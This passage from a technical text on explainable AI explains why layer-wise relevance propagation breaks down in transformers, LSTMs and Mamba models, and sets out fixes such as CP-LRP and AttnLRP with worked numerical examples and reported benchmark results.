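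Each repair removes information that another task might need. A CLIP model that can't recognize text would sort scanned documents poorly, and a detector with added blur may miss hairline cracks. Kauffmann and colleagues report results for the repaired CLIP only on the truck images, and they offer no repair for PubMedCLIP or for the models that rely on people instead of fish.

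## Why the standard rules fail in a transformer

To apply BiLRP to sentence encoders, Vasileiou and Eberle had to treat attention weights and normalisation factors as constants, although both depend on the input. Without a change like this, LRP gives badly distorted results in transformers, because its rules divide a neuron's relevance in proportion to the terms of a sum, and much of what a transformer computes isn't a sum of separate terms.

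### The parts of a transformer block

A transformer represents each token by a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Attention is the part of a block that mixes information from different tokens. Three learned matrices turn the vector of token $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The output for token $j$ is a weighted average of all the values, and the weights depend on how well the query of $j$ matches each key:

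$$m_{ij} = \frac{q_j^\top k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(m_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(m_{lj})}, \qquad y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\, v_i .$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns the matches $m_{ij}$ into positive weights that add up to 1. A block runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

Suppose one head attends to two tokens, with values of 4 and 8 (single numbers, for simplicity) and matches of 1.10 and 0. The first match is about the natural logarithm of 3, so the softmax gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.

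A block also contains a small feed-forward network of linear layers and activations, which the existing rules can handle. Residual connections add the input of each part back to its output. Normalisation layers keep the numbers in a stable range, usually with one of two formulas:

$$\text{LayerNorm:}\;\; y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \varepsilon}} \qquad\qquad \text{RMSNorm:}\;\; y_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k x_k^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

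The mean and variance are computed over the $N$ entries of the vector. The small constant ε prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the ε-rule. Both layers then apply a learned scale, and LayerNorm also adds a learned shift. These steps are linear and cause no new difficulty.

### How scaling the inputs predicts the failures

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, looked for the places where conservation breaks. They started from Gradient × Input, which equals the basic rule in ReLU networks without biases, and wrote it as a propagation rule for any layer:

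$$R_i = x_i \sum_j \frac{R_j}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} .$$

This rule passes on exactly the relevance of $y_j$ if the products $x_i\, \partial y_j/\partial x_i$ add up to $y_j$. If multiplying all the inputs by $t$ multiplies the output by $t^n$, the products add up to $n y_j$, by Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions.

| Operation | Output when all inputs double | Relevance passed on by Gradient × Input |
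|---|---|---|
| Linear layer or ReLU, no bias | doubles | all of it |
| Product of two computed values | quadruples | twice as much as arrived |
| Normalisation | stays almost the same | almost none |
| Softmax | changes by no fixed factor | depends on the input |

### Products and the softmax

The standard rules first run into trouble with products at the weighted average, where attention weights multiply values. The basic rule can treat the weights as constants and divide the output of 5 between the two values as 3 and 2, or treat the values as constants and divide the 5 between the two weights the same way. A backward pass that is meant to reach everything has to do both, so it assigns a total relevance of 10, twice the output.

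Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) proved in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that this doubling happens in every matrix product of two computed quantities. The matches between queries and keys are also such products. If the softmax passed the weights' relevance of 5 down unchanged, the queries and the keys would each receive 5. Together with the 5 that the values receive, the head would have turned 5 units of relevance into 15.

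The softmax has a different problem, which is that its output is nonzero even when its inputs are all zero. When all $N$ matches are zero, every weight is still $1/N$, and a rule has no contributions to assign it to. This also happens at other inputs, though less visibly. In the example, the first match times its gradient accounts for only 0.21 of the first weight of 0.75. The other 0.54 behaves like a bias that isn't stored as a parameter. Over all tokens, these hidden biases add up to 1 and the contributions of the matches add up to zero.

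The matches are also a poor basis for dividing relevance because only their differences affect the output. Under Gradient × Input, the two matches in the example receive relevance scores of −0.82 and 0. Adding 5 to both matches would leave the attention weights unchanged, but the relevance scores would become −4.57 and 3.75.

Proposition 3.1 of Ali and colleagues gives the combined effect of products and softmax on a whole head. Let $x_i$ be the vectors that supply keys and values, let $x'_j$ be those that supply queries, and let $f$ be the model's output. Then Gradient × Input satisfies

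$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2 \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(m, v)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j} .$$

The covariance runs over the tokens, weighted by the attention weights of $j$. It is positive if tokens with better matches also have higher values. The factor of 2 arises because queries and keys each receive this surplus. Ali and colleagues state the proposition for matches and values that average zero, but their derivation gives the same equation without this assumption.

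In the example, the better match belongs to the lower value, so the covariance is negative (−0.82). The head receives a relevance of 5 and passes on 5 − 1.65 = 3.35. If the two values are swapped, the output rises to 7 and the head passes on 8.65. Some heads therefore get too much weight in the explanation and others too little, and the error changes from one input to the next. The error would disappear if matches and values were unrelated, but both are computed from the same tokens.

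### Normalisation

Normalisation destroys far more relevance. Proposition 3.2 of Ali and colleagues states that for LayerNorm

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \Big(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\Big) \sum_i R(y_i) .$$

The fraction of relevance that remains is ε/(ε + Var[x]). With a variance of 1 and the common setting ε = 10⁻⁶, this is about one millionth. For an output score of 10, the input relevances would add up to about 0.00001.

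This happens because the layer removes the overall scale of its input. Doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged, so the credit assigned to its entries sums to zero. RMSNorm behaves the same way, turning the vector (3, 1) into about (1.34, 0.45). If the first output is the score to explain, Gradient × Input assigns 0.13 to the first input and −0.13 to the second. These values correctly describe sensitivity, since raising the second input lowers the first output, but they are useless for dividing the score of 1.34 between the inputs.

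In a layer with hundreds of neurons, the loss is less uniform than the formula suggests. For RMSNorm, with ε negligible, the relevance of each input is

$$R(x_i) = R(y_i) - \frac{y_i^2}{N}\sum_j R(y_j) .$$

Most neurons lose little relevance, but those with unusually large activations can lose much of it or even have its sign flipped. Ali and colleagues show this "relevance collapse" around a vector's peak activation.

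Residual connections don't solve the problem. In many recent language models they carry a block's input around its normalisation layers, but every path still passes through a final normalisation before the output. When Ali and colleagues summed the Gradient × Input relevances for two trained transformers, the sums barely resembled the output scores. For a model that classifies handwritten digits, the sums and scores were almost anticorrelated.

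### Gates in recurrent networks

Researchers had encountered the product problem in recurrent networks before transformers became common. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory. Its gates are neurons with outputs between 0 and 1. Each gate multiplies another neuron, the signal, to control how much of it enters, stays in or leaves the memory.

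*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) introduced a rule for these products that gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2018), which uses relevance to divide a delayed reward among earlier actions, proposed splitting the relevance equally between signal and gate. Another option was to divide it in proportion to the two activations, as if the product were a sum.

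In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) compared the rules on two tasks. In the first, they trained 50 tiny LSTMs to subtract one of two marked numbers in a sequence from the other, so only those two numbers should receive relevance. In the second, they removed up to three words from film reviews, most relevant first, and measured how much a sentiment classifier's accuracy fell. They scaled this drop so that removing random words scores 0. Removing words in order of how much the predicted probability falls when each word's vector is set to zero scores 100.

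| Rule for gate $g$ and signal $s$ | Gate's fraction | Relevance of 1 divided between $g = 0.5$ and $s = -0.4$ | Relevance on the right numbers | Word-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 0 | 0 and 1 | 99.3% | 97 |
| Half each | 1/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 42.3% | −3 |
| Proportional | $g/(g+s)$ | 5 and −4 | 15.0% | 15 |
| Proportional to absolute values | $\lvert g\rvert/(\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert)$ | 0.56 and 0.44 | 15.1% | −1 |

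Only the first rule worked. It also did better on the reviews than Gradient × Input, which scored 66. Poerner and colleagues, in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018), likewise gave the gates no relevance, citing earlier evidence that LRP works badly in LSTMs when it includes the gates.

The half split probably fails in an LSTM because the network multiplies its memory by a "forget" gate at every step. Each multiplication sends half the relevance to whatever set the gate, so a number read ten steps earlier receives only $1/2^{10}$, or about a tenth of a percent, of the relevance that started down this path. Attention can reach a distant token in a single step, so the LSTM result does not rule out equal splits in attention, and AttnLRP later returned to them.

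*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) justifies the signal-takes-all rule with deep Taylor decomposition. The product is $\mathrm{sigm}(z_g)\tanh(z_s)$, where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the total inputs to the gate and the signal. The sigmoid is never zero, so the product is zero only when $z_s = 0$. The nearest such point has the same $z_g$, so the gate receives no relevance and the signal receives all of it. The first-order expansion around this point isn't exact because tanh levels off. For $z_s = 2$, the first-order term is $2\,\mathrm{sigm}(z_g)$, but the product is only about $0.96\,\mathrm{sigm}(z_g)$. The expansion is exact if the signal uses a ReLU or no activation.

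The argument depends on the activations. If the signal also goes through a sigmoid, neither factor can reach zero, and Arras and colleagues note that a different rule may be better. They also describe LSTMs redesigned to be easier to explain, for instance by fixing the forget gate at 1 so that relevance no longer fades with each step back in time.

Attention weights resemble gates, since a softmax output is also never zero. Ali and colleagues treat the weights as constants, as was done earlier with gates, so that all the relevance goes to the values. In both kinds of network, a word that matters only because it opens a gate or directs attention to another word therefore gets no relevance.

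### Three early versions for attention

*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to apply LRP to a model with attention, in this case a recurrent translation network. It used the relevance of individual words to analyse translation errors. It gave no special rules for attention, so later authors had to infer how the method handles it. Arras and colleagues list the method under the proportional rule for gates. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the method passes relevance through the softmax unchanged and applies the basic rule to the product of weights and values.

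Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, worked out rules for a full transformer. They wanted to know how much each translated word depends on the source sentence and how much on the part of the translation already written. This question calls for a method that divides up a fixed total. For the softmax, normalisation and residual connections, they used a first-order expansion with zero as the reference point, and counted the contribution of input $i$ to output $j$ as

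$$z_{ij} = \frac{f_j(0)}{n} + \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}(x)\; x_i ,$$

where $f_j$ is the layer's function for that output and $n$ is its number of inputs. The softmax's output at zero thus goes to all the matches in equal parts. Everywhere else they used the z+-rule. They chose it after looking at heatmaps, because giving negative contributions equal weight produced patterns that made no sense to them.

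The source sentence mattered less as the translation grew longer. Replacing the beginning of the translation with a random sentence also sharply reduced the source's share, which fits earlier reports that such models can stop relying on the source and invent text. Models trained on more data relied more on the source. These comparisons are more trustworthy than the shares themselves. Achtibat and colleagues show that the z+-rule also counts products twice, which may give too much weight to information that passes through many attention layers, but this should affect all the models similarly.

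Chefer and colleagues correct the double counting by applying the basic rule to both factors of a product and then rescaling the results. Each factor receives a share of the incoming relevance in proportion to the absolute value of its total before rescaling. In a product the two totals are equal, so each factor receives half.

They use the same rescaling for residual connections, where the basic rule conserves relevance but can produce huge values. Suppose a residual connection carries the value 100 and the attention output is −99, so their sum is 1. The basic rule splits a relevance of 1 into 100 and −99. With the rescaling, the two branches receive 0.503 and 0.497. These values are small, but the attention output now has positive relevance even though it lowered the sum by 99.

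| | Softmax | Products | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | passes relevance on unchanged (inferred) | basic rule, counts twice | no rule given |
| Voita and colleagues | expansion, output at zero shared equally | z+-rule, counts twice | same expansion |
| Chefer and colleagues | passes relevance on unchanged | basic rule, then rescaled | passes relevance on unchanged |

### Why the scores exploded

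All three versions pass on the relevance that belongs to the softmax's hidden bias. Achtibat and colleagues tested the effect in the language model Llama 2-7b. They gave it a passage about Mount Everest, asked how high an expedition had climbed in 1922, and explained one token of the correct answer, using their own rules in every layer except the softmax. When they shared the bias equally among the matches or passed relevance through unchanged, the relevances ranged from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵ and the heatmaps looked like random noise. With AttnLRP, which does not pass on the bias's share, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4, as they did when the attention weights were treated as constants.

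The explosion starts one step below the softmax. A match close to zero can have a large attention weight, and both treatments then assign it a sizeable relevance. But the match is a sum of query–key products, and it may be close to zero only because these nearly cancel. For example, products of 2.001 and −2 give a match of 0.001. If that match has a relevance of 1, the basic rule assigns the products relevances of 2,001 and −2,000. Four or five such steps in a row are enough to reach 10¹⁵.

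Near-cancellation usually does less harm in a ReLU network. A neuron's relevance there is its activation times a factor, so a neuron with a tiny activation has little relevance to pass on. With a factor of 1, a neuron with an activation of 0.001 would pass down only 2.001 and −2. The softmax removes this link between small values and small relevance because it gives a match of zero a weight well above zero. A larger ε would limit the numbers, but only by absorbing relevance at places with no particular meaning.

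The test uses only one passage, but Achtibat and colleagues also saw instabilities in preliminary experiments, so they left the versions of Voita and Chefer out of their main comparison. The test is strong evidence against combining either softmax treatment with the ε-rule. It is weaker evidence about the complete method of Voita and colleagues, which uses the z+-rule. That rule never assigns an input more than a neuron's total relevance, so cancelling contributions can't inflate the relevance scores in this way.

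### Relevance combined with attention maps

Chefer and colleagues base their explanation on the relevance of the attention weights in each block, rather than the relevance of the input, and combine the blocks in a separate calculation. This calculation builds on attention rollout, an earlier method that estimates how much each token influences the output by multiplying the attention maps (the tables of attention weights) of all blocks. Rollout gives the same heatmap for every class because it doesn't use the class score. Ordinary LRP had nearly the same defect in the vision transformer they tested, where its heatmaps hardly changed between classes.

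To make the result specific to a class, they multiply the relevance $R^{(b)}$ of each attention weight in block $b$ by the gradient $\nabla A^{(b)}$ of the class score with respect to that weight. They keep the positive results, average them over the heads and multiply the blocks together:

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^+ , \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)} \bar{A}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(B)} .$$

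The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connections. The heatmap is the row of $C$ for the classification token, a special token that the model uses to predict the class.

The method was tested on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by removing the most relevant pixels first and measuring the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. It scored 17.0, compared with 20.1 for rollout and 41.9 for LRP carried all the way to the pixels. Using the relevance of the last attention map alone scored 19.6, so most of the improvement over full LRP came from not going down to the pixels. Multiplying by the gradient also helped, since using the attention weights instead worsened the score to 18.2.

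However, the method loses most of the properties that distinguish LRP. The values no longer add up to the class score, so one can't read them as shares of it. The method also discards negative results, which removes evidence against the class. It assigns values to tokens, which in this model are patches of 16 × 16 pixels, but not to neurons outside the attention maps. Achtibat and colleagues note that the result is closer to a squared relevance than to relevance itself, because relevance already contains the gradient as a factor and the method multiplies by it again. They also report that a later version by Chefer and colleagues dropped the relevance, weighted the attention maps by the gradient alone, and gave more faithful explanations for layers in which one sequence attends to another.

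## Treating attention weights and normalisation as constants

Ali and colleagues fix the conservation errors in attention and normalisation by treating the attention weights and normalisation factors as constants when explaining an output. The model still computes them from the input as usual. With these values fixed, both layers are linear for that input, so the basic rule applies. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation".

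### The two rules

With the weights $p_{ij}$ fixed, an attention head only adds up values, each multiplied by a constant. The basic rule therefore gives

$$R(v_i) = \sum_j \frac{p_{ij}\, v_i}{\sum_{i'} p_{i'j}\, v_{i'}}\, R(y_j) ,$$

separately for each dimension of the value vectors. Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are 4 and −1. The output is 3 − 0.25 = 2.75. If its relevance is also 2.75, the tokens receive 3 and −0.25, and the queries and keys receive nothing. Plain Gradient × Input would give the values the same relevance, but it would also send 1.03 to the queries and another 1.03 to the keys (if the matches are 1.10 and 0, as in the earlier example). The head would then pass on 4.81 in total.

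In LayerNorm, the only non-linear step is the division by the standard deviation. Once that number is fixed, subtracting the mean is all that remains, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The fixed factor cancels, which leaves

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{N})}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j} - \frac{1}{N})}\, R(y_j) ,$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Take the vector (5, 1, 0), with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.16. Its first output is 3/2.16 ≈ 1.39. If that output is the score to explain, the three entries receive 1.54, −0.15 and 0. The second entry counts against the output because it raises the mean that the layer subtracts. Under plain Gradient × Input, the three relevances would add up to almost zero.

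RMSNorm is simpler because it does not subtract the mean. With the normalisation factor held constant, each output depends only on its own input, so that input receives all of the output's relevance. For the vector (3, 1) from the previous section, the first input now receives the full 1.34 instead of 0.13.

The LayerNorm rule restores conservation, but the way it divides the score among the inputs changes when the same constant is added to all of them. Adding 10 to every entry of (5, 1, 0) leaves the output unchanged, yet the relevances become 4.63, −1.70 and −1.54, which still add up to 1.39.

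### Implementation by detaching

Neither rule needs a backward pass of its own. Deep-learning software computes gradients automatically, and it can treat any computed value as a constant while doing so, which is called detaching. CP-LRP detaches two quantities and then runs Gradient × Input:

```
# attention head
p = detach(softmax(match(q, k)))
y = sum(p * v)

# LayerNorm
s = detach(sqrt(variance(x) + eps))
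y = (x - mean(x)) / s

# explanation
relevance = embedding * gradient(score, embedding)
```

Detaching changes no value in the forward pass, so the model makes exactly the same predictions. Only the gradients change.

A short proof shows that this gives the attention rule. Assume that Gradient × Input gives the relevance at the head's output, so that $R(y_j) = y_j\, \partial f/\partial y_j$. Because the weights are constants, the chain rule has a single path from each value to each output:

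$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i} = \sum_j p_{ij}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j} = \sum_j p_{ij}\, \frac{R(y_j)}{y_j} .$$

Multiplying both sides by $v_i$ gives the rule, because the sum in the rule's denominator is $y_j$. No gradient reaches the queries and keys, so their relevance is zero.

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove the same equivalence for the other layers of a transformer. They also note that the gradient version needs no stabilising ε because it never divides by $y_j$.

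They also point out that early implementations, including that of Ali and colleagues, had no rule for the activation functions in the feed-forward layers. An activation function has one input and one output, so all the relevance should pass through it. Gradient × Input does this automatically for ReLU, but not for the smooth activations common in transformers. For example, with SiLU, which computes $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, it passes on 127% of the relevance when the input is 1 and 27% when it is −1. The remedy is again to detach a factor, by writing the activation $g(x)$ as $x$ times $g(x)/x$ and treating $g(x)/x$ as a constant. According to Arras and colleagues, the first implementation for a complete transformer appeared in 2023.

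Detaching also saves time, because the software backpropagates through fewer paths. On film reviews, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.017 for plain Gradient × Input.

### Experiments on nine datasets

Ali and colleagues tested the two rules separately and together. Seven of their nine datasets contain text: film reviews (IMDB and SST-2), tweets labelled for emotion, hate or sentiment, and two collections of dialogue (Meld-S and Semaine). The other two contain graphs, for which they used Graphormer, a transformer adapted to such data. One consists of handwritten digits split into small patches of pixels, and the other (BACE) of molecules that may or may not block a certain enzyme.

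Their first perturbation test starts with an empty input, with a placeholder for every word. It then restores the words (or graph nodes) from most to least relevant and records the predicted probability of the correct class. The table gives the area under the resulting probability curve, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Random order | Gradient × Input | Attention rule | LayerNorm rule | Both rules |
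|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | .673 | .920 | .911 | .935 | .939 |
| SST-2 | .664 | .847 | .855 | .907 | .908 |
| Tweets, emotion | .516 | .652 | .675 | .735 | .750 |
| Tweets, hate | .640 | .772 | .797 | .829 | .838 |
| Tweets, sentiment | .484 | .651 | .668 | .710 | .713 |
| Meld-S | .460 | .591 | .594 | .632 | .635 |
| Semaine | .432 | .529 | .544 | .593 | .606 |
| BACE | .624 | .646 | .645 | .702 | .707 |
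| Digits | .324 | .942 | .942 | .947 | .948 |

The LayerNorm rule accounts for most of the gain. On SST-2, it alone provides 0.060 of the 0.061 total improvement. Averaged over the nine datasets, the LayerNorm rule alone raises the score by 0.049, the attention rule alone raises it by 0.009, and the two together raise it by 0.055. On IMDB and BACE, the attention rule alone did slightly worse than plain Gradient × Input. These results fit the theory, in which normalisation does far more damage than attention.

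The second test removes words or nodes in order of increasing absolute relevance and measures the squared change in the model's output, so lower is better. The attention rule makes more difference in this test than in the first. On SST-2 the error was 2.10 for Gradient × Input, 1.78 with the LayerNorm rule, and 1.56 with the LayerNorm and attention rules together. The combination had the best score on all nine datasets in both tests, ahead of attention rollout and of Chefer and colleagues' later gradient-weighted method.

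These results are strong evidence for freezing the normalisation factor, but weaker evidence for freezing the attention weights. Adding the attention rule to the LayerNorm rule helped every time, but sometimes by as little as 0.001. Ali and colleagues also compared frozen weights only with the raw gradient through the softmax, and not with a better way of propagating relevance through the weights.

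Ali and colleagues also checked conservation for two of the models, SST-2 and the digits, by plotting the summed input relevances against the output score. With both rules, the points lay much closer to the diagonal than with Gradient × Input. Ali and colleagues attribute the remaining deviations to biases, though the missing activation rule may have contributed. The rules conserve relevance by construction, so this check mainly confirms that the derivation and the code are right.

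### Names in a sentiment classifier

Ali and colleagues applied their method to look for bias in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They used a publicly available copy trained to classify the film reviews in SST-2. Bias tests often insert different names into a template such as "… is a successful …" and compare the predictions. Such sentences may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model can behave erratically on them. Ali and colleagues used the real reviews instead. They explained the difference between the positive and negative outputs, then collected the relevance of every personal name.

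They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but the extremes of the ranking looked less neutral. The names that pushed most strongly towards a positive classification included "lee", "barry" and "coen", which they describe as common Western male names. At the negative end were "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro". The highest-ranked woman was Sally Jesse Raphael, and they attributed her position to her surname, which is usually a man's first name.

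Relevance is useful here because it separates a name's contribution from that of the surrounding words. A simple correlation between names and predicted sentiment would also reflect the fact that some people appear in better films. But the model may have learned the same association. "Coen" is the surname of two admired directors, so its positive relevance may reflect their reputation among reviewers rather than gender or ethnicity. Relevance scores show that the name contributed to the prediction, but they don't show why. A few names from each end of a ranking are also weak evidence for a general pattern. Swapping names within the same reviews would test for bias more directly.

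### What frozen weights leave out

CP-LRP cannot explain why the model attended where it did. In the example head, the token with the value 4 receives most of the credit because its weight is 0.75. If the query had reversed the two weights, the output would have been 0.25 instead of 2.75. The token that supplied the query therefore had a large effect on the output, but CP-LRP assigns it no relevance for that effect. It may still receive relevance through other routes, such as the residual connections or heads that use it as a value.

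Achtibat and colleagues' main objection is that stopping relevance at the softmax improved the explanations considerably but left open how LRP should handle non-linear operations. Leaving out the softmax probably matters most when a model looks something up. If someone asks for the year of an event described in a long document, the words of the question may serve mainly to direct attention to the right sentence. By contrast, a word like "disgusting" in a film review is itself evidence of the reviewer's opinion. Most of the 2022 datasets are more like the film review, so they were not well suited to exposing the problem.

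The objection is weaker for normalisation. The frozen factor is one number for the whole vector, so it can't favour one token over another the way attention weights do. Achtibat and colleagues also accept that strict conservation makes sense for RMSNorm, because its output is zero when its input is zero, but they reject it for the softmax, which gives a nonzero output for a zero input.

One argument for freezing the attention weights is that the scores are stable, as in the Llama 2 test, because no relevance enters the softmax. The deep Taylor argument that Arras and colleagues made for LSTM gates also applies to attention, where it is exact because softmax weights are never zero and values have no activation function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that freezing the weights brings relevance closer to the effect of removing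 single words, mainly in the middle and late layers.

Much of the disagreement is about what question an explanation should answer. CP-LRP takes the model's attention as given and identifies which tokens supplied the content of the output. Which tokens did so is a well-defined question, but readers of a heatmap may easily assume that a word with no relevance had no influence, when it could have affected the output through the attention weights.

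### The same device in state-space models

State-space models are an alternative to transformers whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, where that of attention grows with its square. The best known is Mamba. It reads a sequence step by step and keeps a state $h_t$, from which it computes an output $y_t$:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t , \qquad y_t = C_t h_t .$$

These equations would be linear if $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ were fixed, but Mamba computes them from the input, so what it keeps and forgets can vary at each step. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) showed that this dependence breaks conservation under Gradient × Input, and they detached all three so that the backward pass treats them as constants. For example, let $A_t = 0.5$, $B_t = C_t = 1$, and let the inputs be 4 and then 1. The state is first 4 and then 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3, so the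 final output is 3 and the two inputs receive relevances of 2 and 1.

Two other parts of Mamba needed changes. For its SiLU activations, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues detached the sigmoid. The other part is a gate that multiplies the output of the state-space layer in each block. Gradient × Input counts such a product twice, so they rewrote it as

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\, z_A z_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\, [z_A z_B]_{\text{detached}} ,$$

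where $z_A$ is the output of the state-space layer and $z_B$ is the gate. This leaves the value of $y$ unchanged but halves its gradient, so each factor receives half the relevance. For the normalisation layers they adopted Ali and colleagues' rule.

In perturbation tests, measured by the area between the two curves, the method scored best in all 13 combinations of model and dataset. On ImageNet photographs, for instance, it scored 4.72, compared with 2.55 for LRP with only the normalisation rule and −0.02 for Gradient × Input. Undoing one change at a time showed how much each contributed:

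| Version | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Sigmoid in SiLU not detached | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Gate product left unchanged | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate detached, all relevance to $z_A$ | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| $A_t$, $B_t$, $C_t$ not detached | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Freezing the parameters of the state-space layer matters by far the most. Freezing the gate gave worse results than leaving the double counting uncorrected. The result for LSTMs was the reverse, probably because the gate is in a different position. Unlike an LSTM's forget gate, Mamba's gate is outside the recurrence and applies once per block, so relevance can travel back through the sequence without being halved at every step.

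Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the method to examine how far back in a text Mamba uses information. They had a small Mamba model continue 127 documents of up to 8,192 tokens and found the ten most relevant tokens for each new word. Most were among the last few tokens, but others were spread throughout the document. When the model completed a sentence with the release year of an album, 1972, the relevant tokens included dates from much earlier in the text.

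## Sending relevance through the attention weights

CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so it gives a token no relevance for directing attention. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also sends relevance through the weights. It starts at the output of an attention head and goes back through the product of weights and values, then the softmax, then the product of queries and keys.

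The head from the previous section turns matches of 1.0986 and 0 into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The two tokens have values of 4 and −1, so the head's output and relevance are both 2.75.

### The product of weights and values

The output is a sum with one product per token. The ε-rule can divide the relevance among these products, which gives 3 and −0.25, but each product's relevance must then be split between its two factors. AttnLRP does this with the uniform rule, which divides the relevance of a product of $N$ factors equally:

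$$R(x_i) = \frac{1}{N}\, R(x_1 x_2 \cdots x_N) .$$

The first token's weight and value therefore receive 1.5 each, and the second token's receive −0.125 each. The weights get 1.375 in total, and so do the values. This conserves the relevance of 2.75, which the basic rule would have doubled.

Achtibat and colleagues give two justifications for the equal split, one of which is a Taylor expansion at the actual input. For the product 0.75 × 4 = 3, multiplying each factor by the product's slope with respect to that factor gives 3. These first-order terms add up to 6, so the expansion needs a constant of −3 to equal the product. Dividing this constant equally between the factors leaves 1.5 for each, as does scaling both terms down so that they add up to 3.

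The other justification is the Shapley value with zero as the reference value. If the factors change from zero to their actual values one at a time, the product stays zero until the last factor changes, and then it becomes 3. Each factor comes last in half of the orders, so each receives half.

The Shapley argument depends heavily on using zero as the reference, which a softmax weight can never reach. If the reference weight were 0.5, as with equal attention to both tokens, the Shapley value would give 0.5 to the weight and 2.5 to the value. The deep Taylor argument for LSTM gates assigns all the relevance to the value. An equal split is a reasonable convention, but other defensible reference points lead to other splits.

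In a real head the values are vectors, and one weight multiplies every entry of a value vector. The weight collects relevance from all of these entries. Writing $r$ for the entry, the combined rule is

$$R(p_{ij}) = \sum_r \frac{p_{ij}\, v_{ir}}{2\, y_{jr} + \varepsilon}\, R(y_{jr}) , \qquad R(v_{ir}) = \sum_j \frac{p_{ij}\, v_{ir}}{2\, y_{jr} + \varepsilon}\, R(y_{jr}) .$$

### The softmax rule

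The weights now have relevances of 1.5 and −0.125, which have to reach the matches. AttnLRP approximates the softmax by its slopes at the actual input. For a single query, these are

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial m_i} = \begin{cases} p_i (1 - p_i) & \text{if } i = j \\ -p_i\, p_j & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The contribution of match $i$ to weight $j$ is $m_i$ times the slope, and the match receives the corresponding fraction of the weight's relevance. Adding up over all the weights gives

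$$R(m_i) = m_i \Big( R(p_i) - p_i \sum_l R(p_l) \Big) .$$

In the example, the first match receives 1.0986 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.375) ≈ 0.515, and the second receives nothing because its value is zero. The total relevance of the weights is 1.375, so 0.860 is left over. This remainder belongs to the constant term of the expansion, which is the softmax's hidden bias. AttnLRP does not propagate it further, just as the ε-rule does not propagate the relevance assigned to a neuron's bias.

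The bracket in the formula compares the relevance of a weight with what it would receive if the total were divided in proportion to attention. With one value per token, it equals

$$p_i\,(v_i - y)\,\frac{R(y)}{2y} .$$

If the output and its relevance have the same sign, the bracket is positive for tokens whose value is above the head's output. This makes sense because increasing the attention weight on such a token would raise the output.

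The softmax can absorb a substantial share of the relevance, 31% in the example head. If all the matches were zero, the head would average the values, and AttnLRP would discard half of the head's relevance. CP-LRP would assign all the relevance to the values, which seems to describe such a head better.

### Why absorption keeps the scores stable

Earlier methods forced the softmax to conserve relevance, which made the scores explode in the Llama 2 test. AttnLRP avoids this problem. To see how it arises, suppose the second match in the example is 0.001 instead of 0, and is the sum of two query–key products, 1.001 and −1. If the softmax passed on the weight's relevance of −0.125 unchanged, the ε-rule would assign about −125 and 125 to the products.

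Under the softmax rule, the match receives a relevance of only about −0.0005, and the products receive −0.47 and 0.47. The rule multiplies by the match and the next step divides by it, so the products' relevance stays moderate however close the match is to zero.

One could also drop the constant term and scale up the remaining contributions until they conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues point out that this can reverse signs. In the original example, the second weight has negative relevance because it multiplies the value −1. Raising the first match lowers that weight, so the first match should get positive relevance through it, and under AttnLRP it gets 0.103. With rescaling, it would instead receive the weight's entire relevance of −0.125, because it is the only nonzero match.

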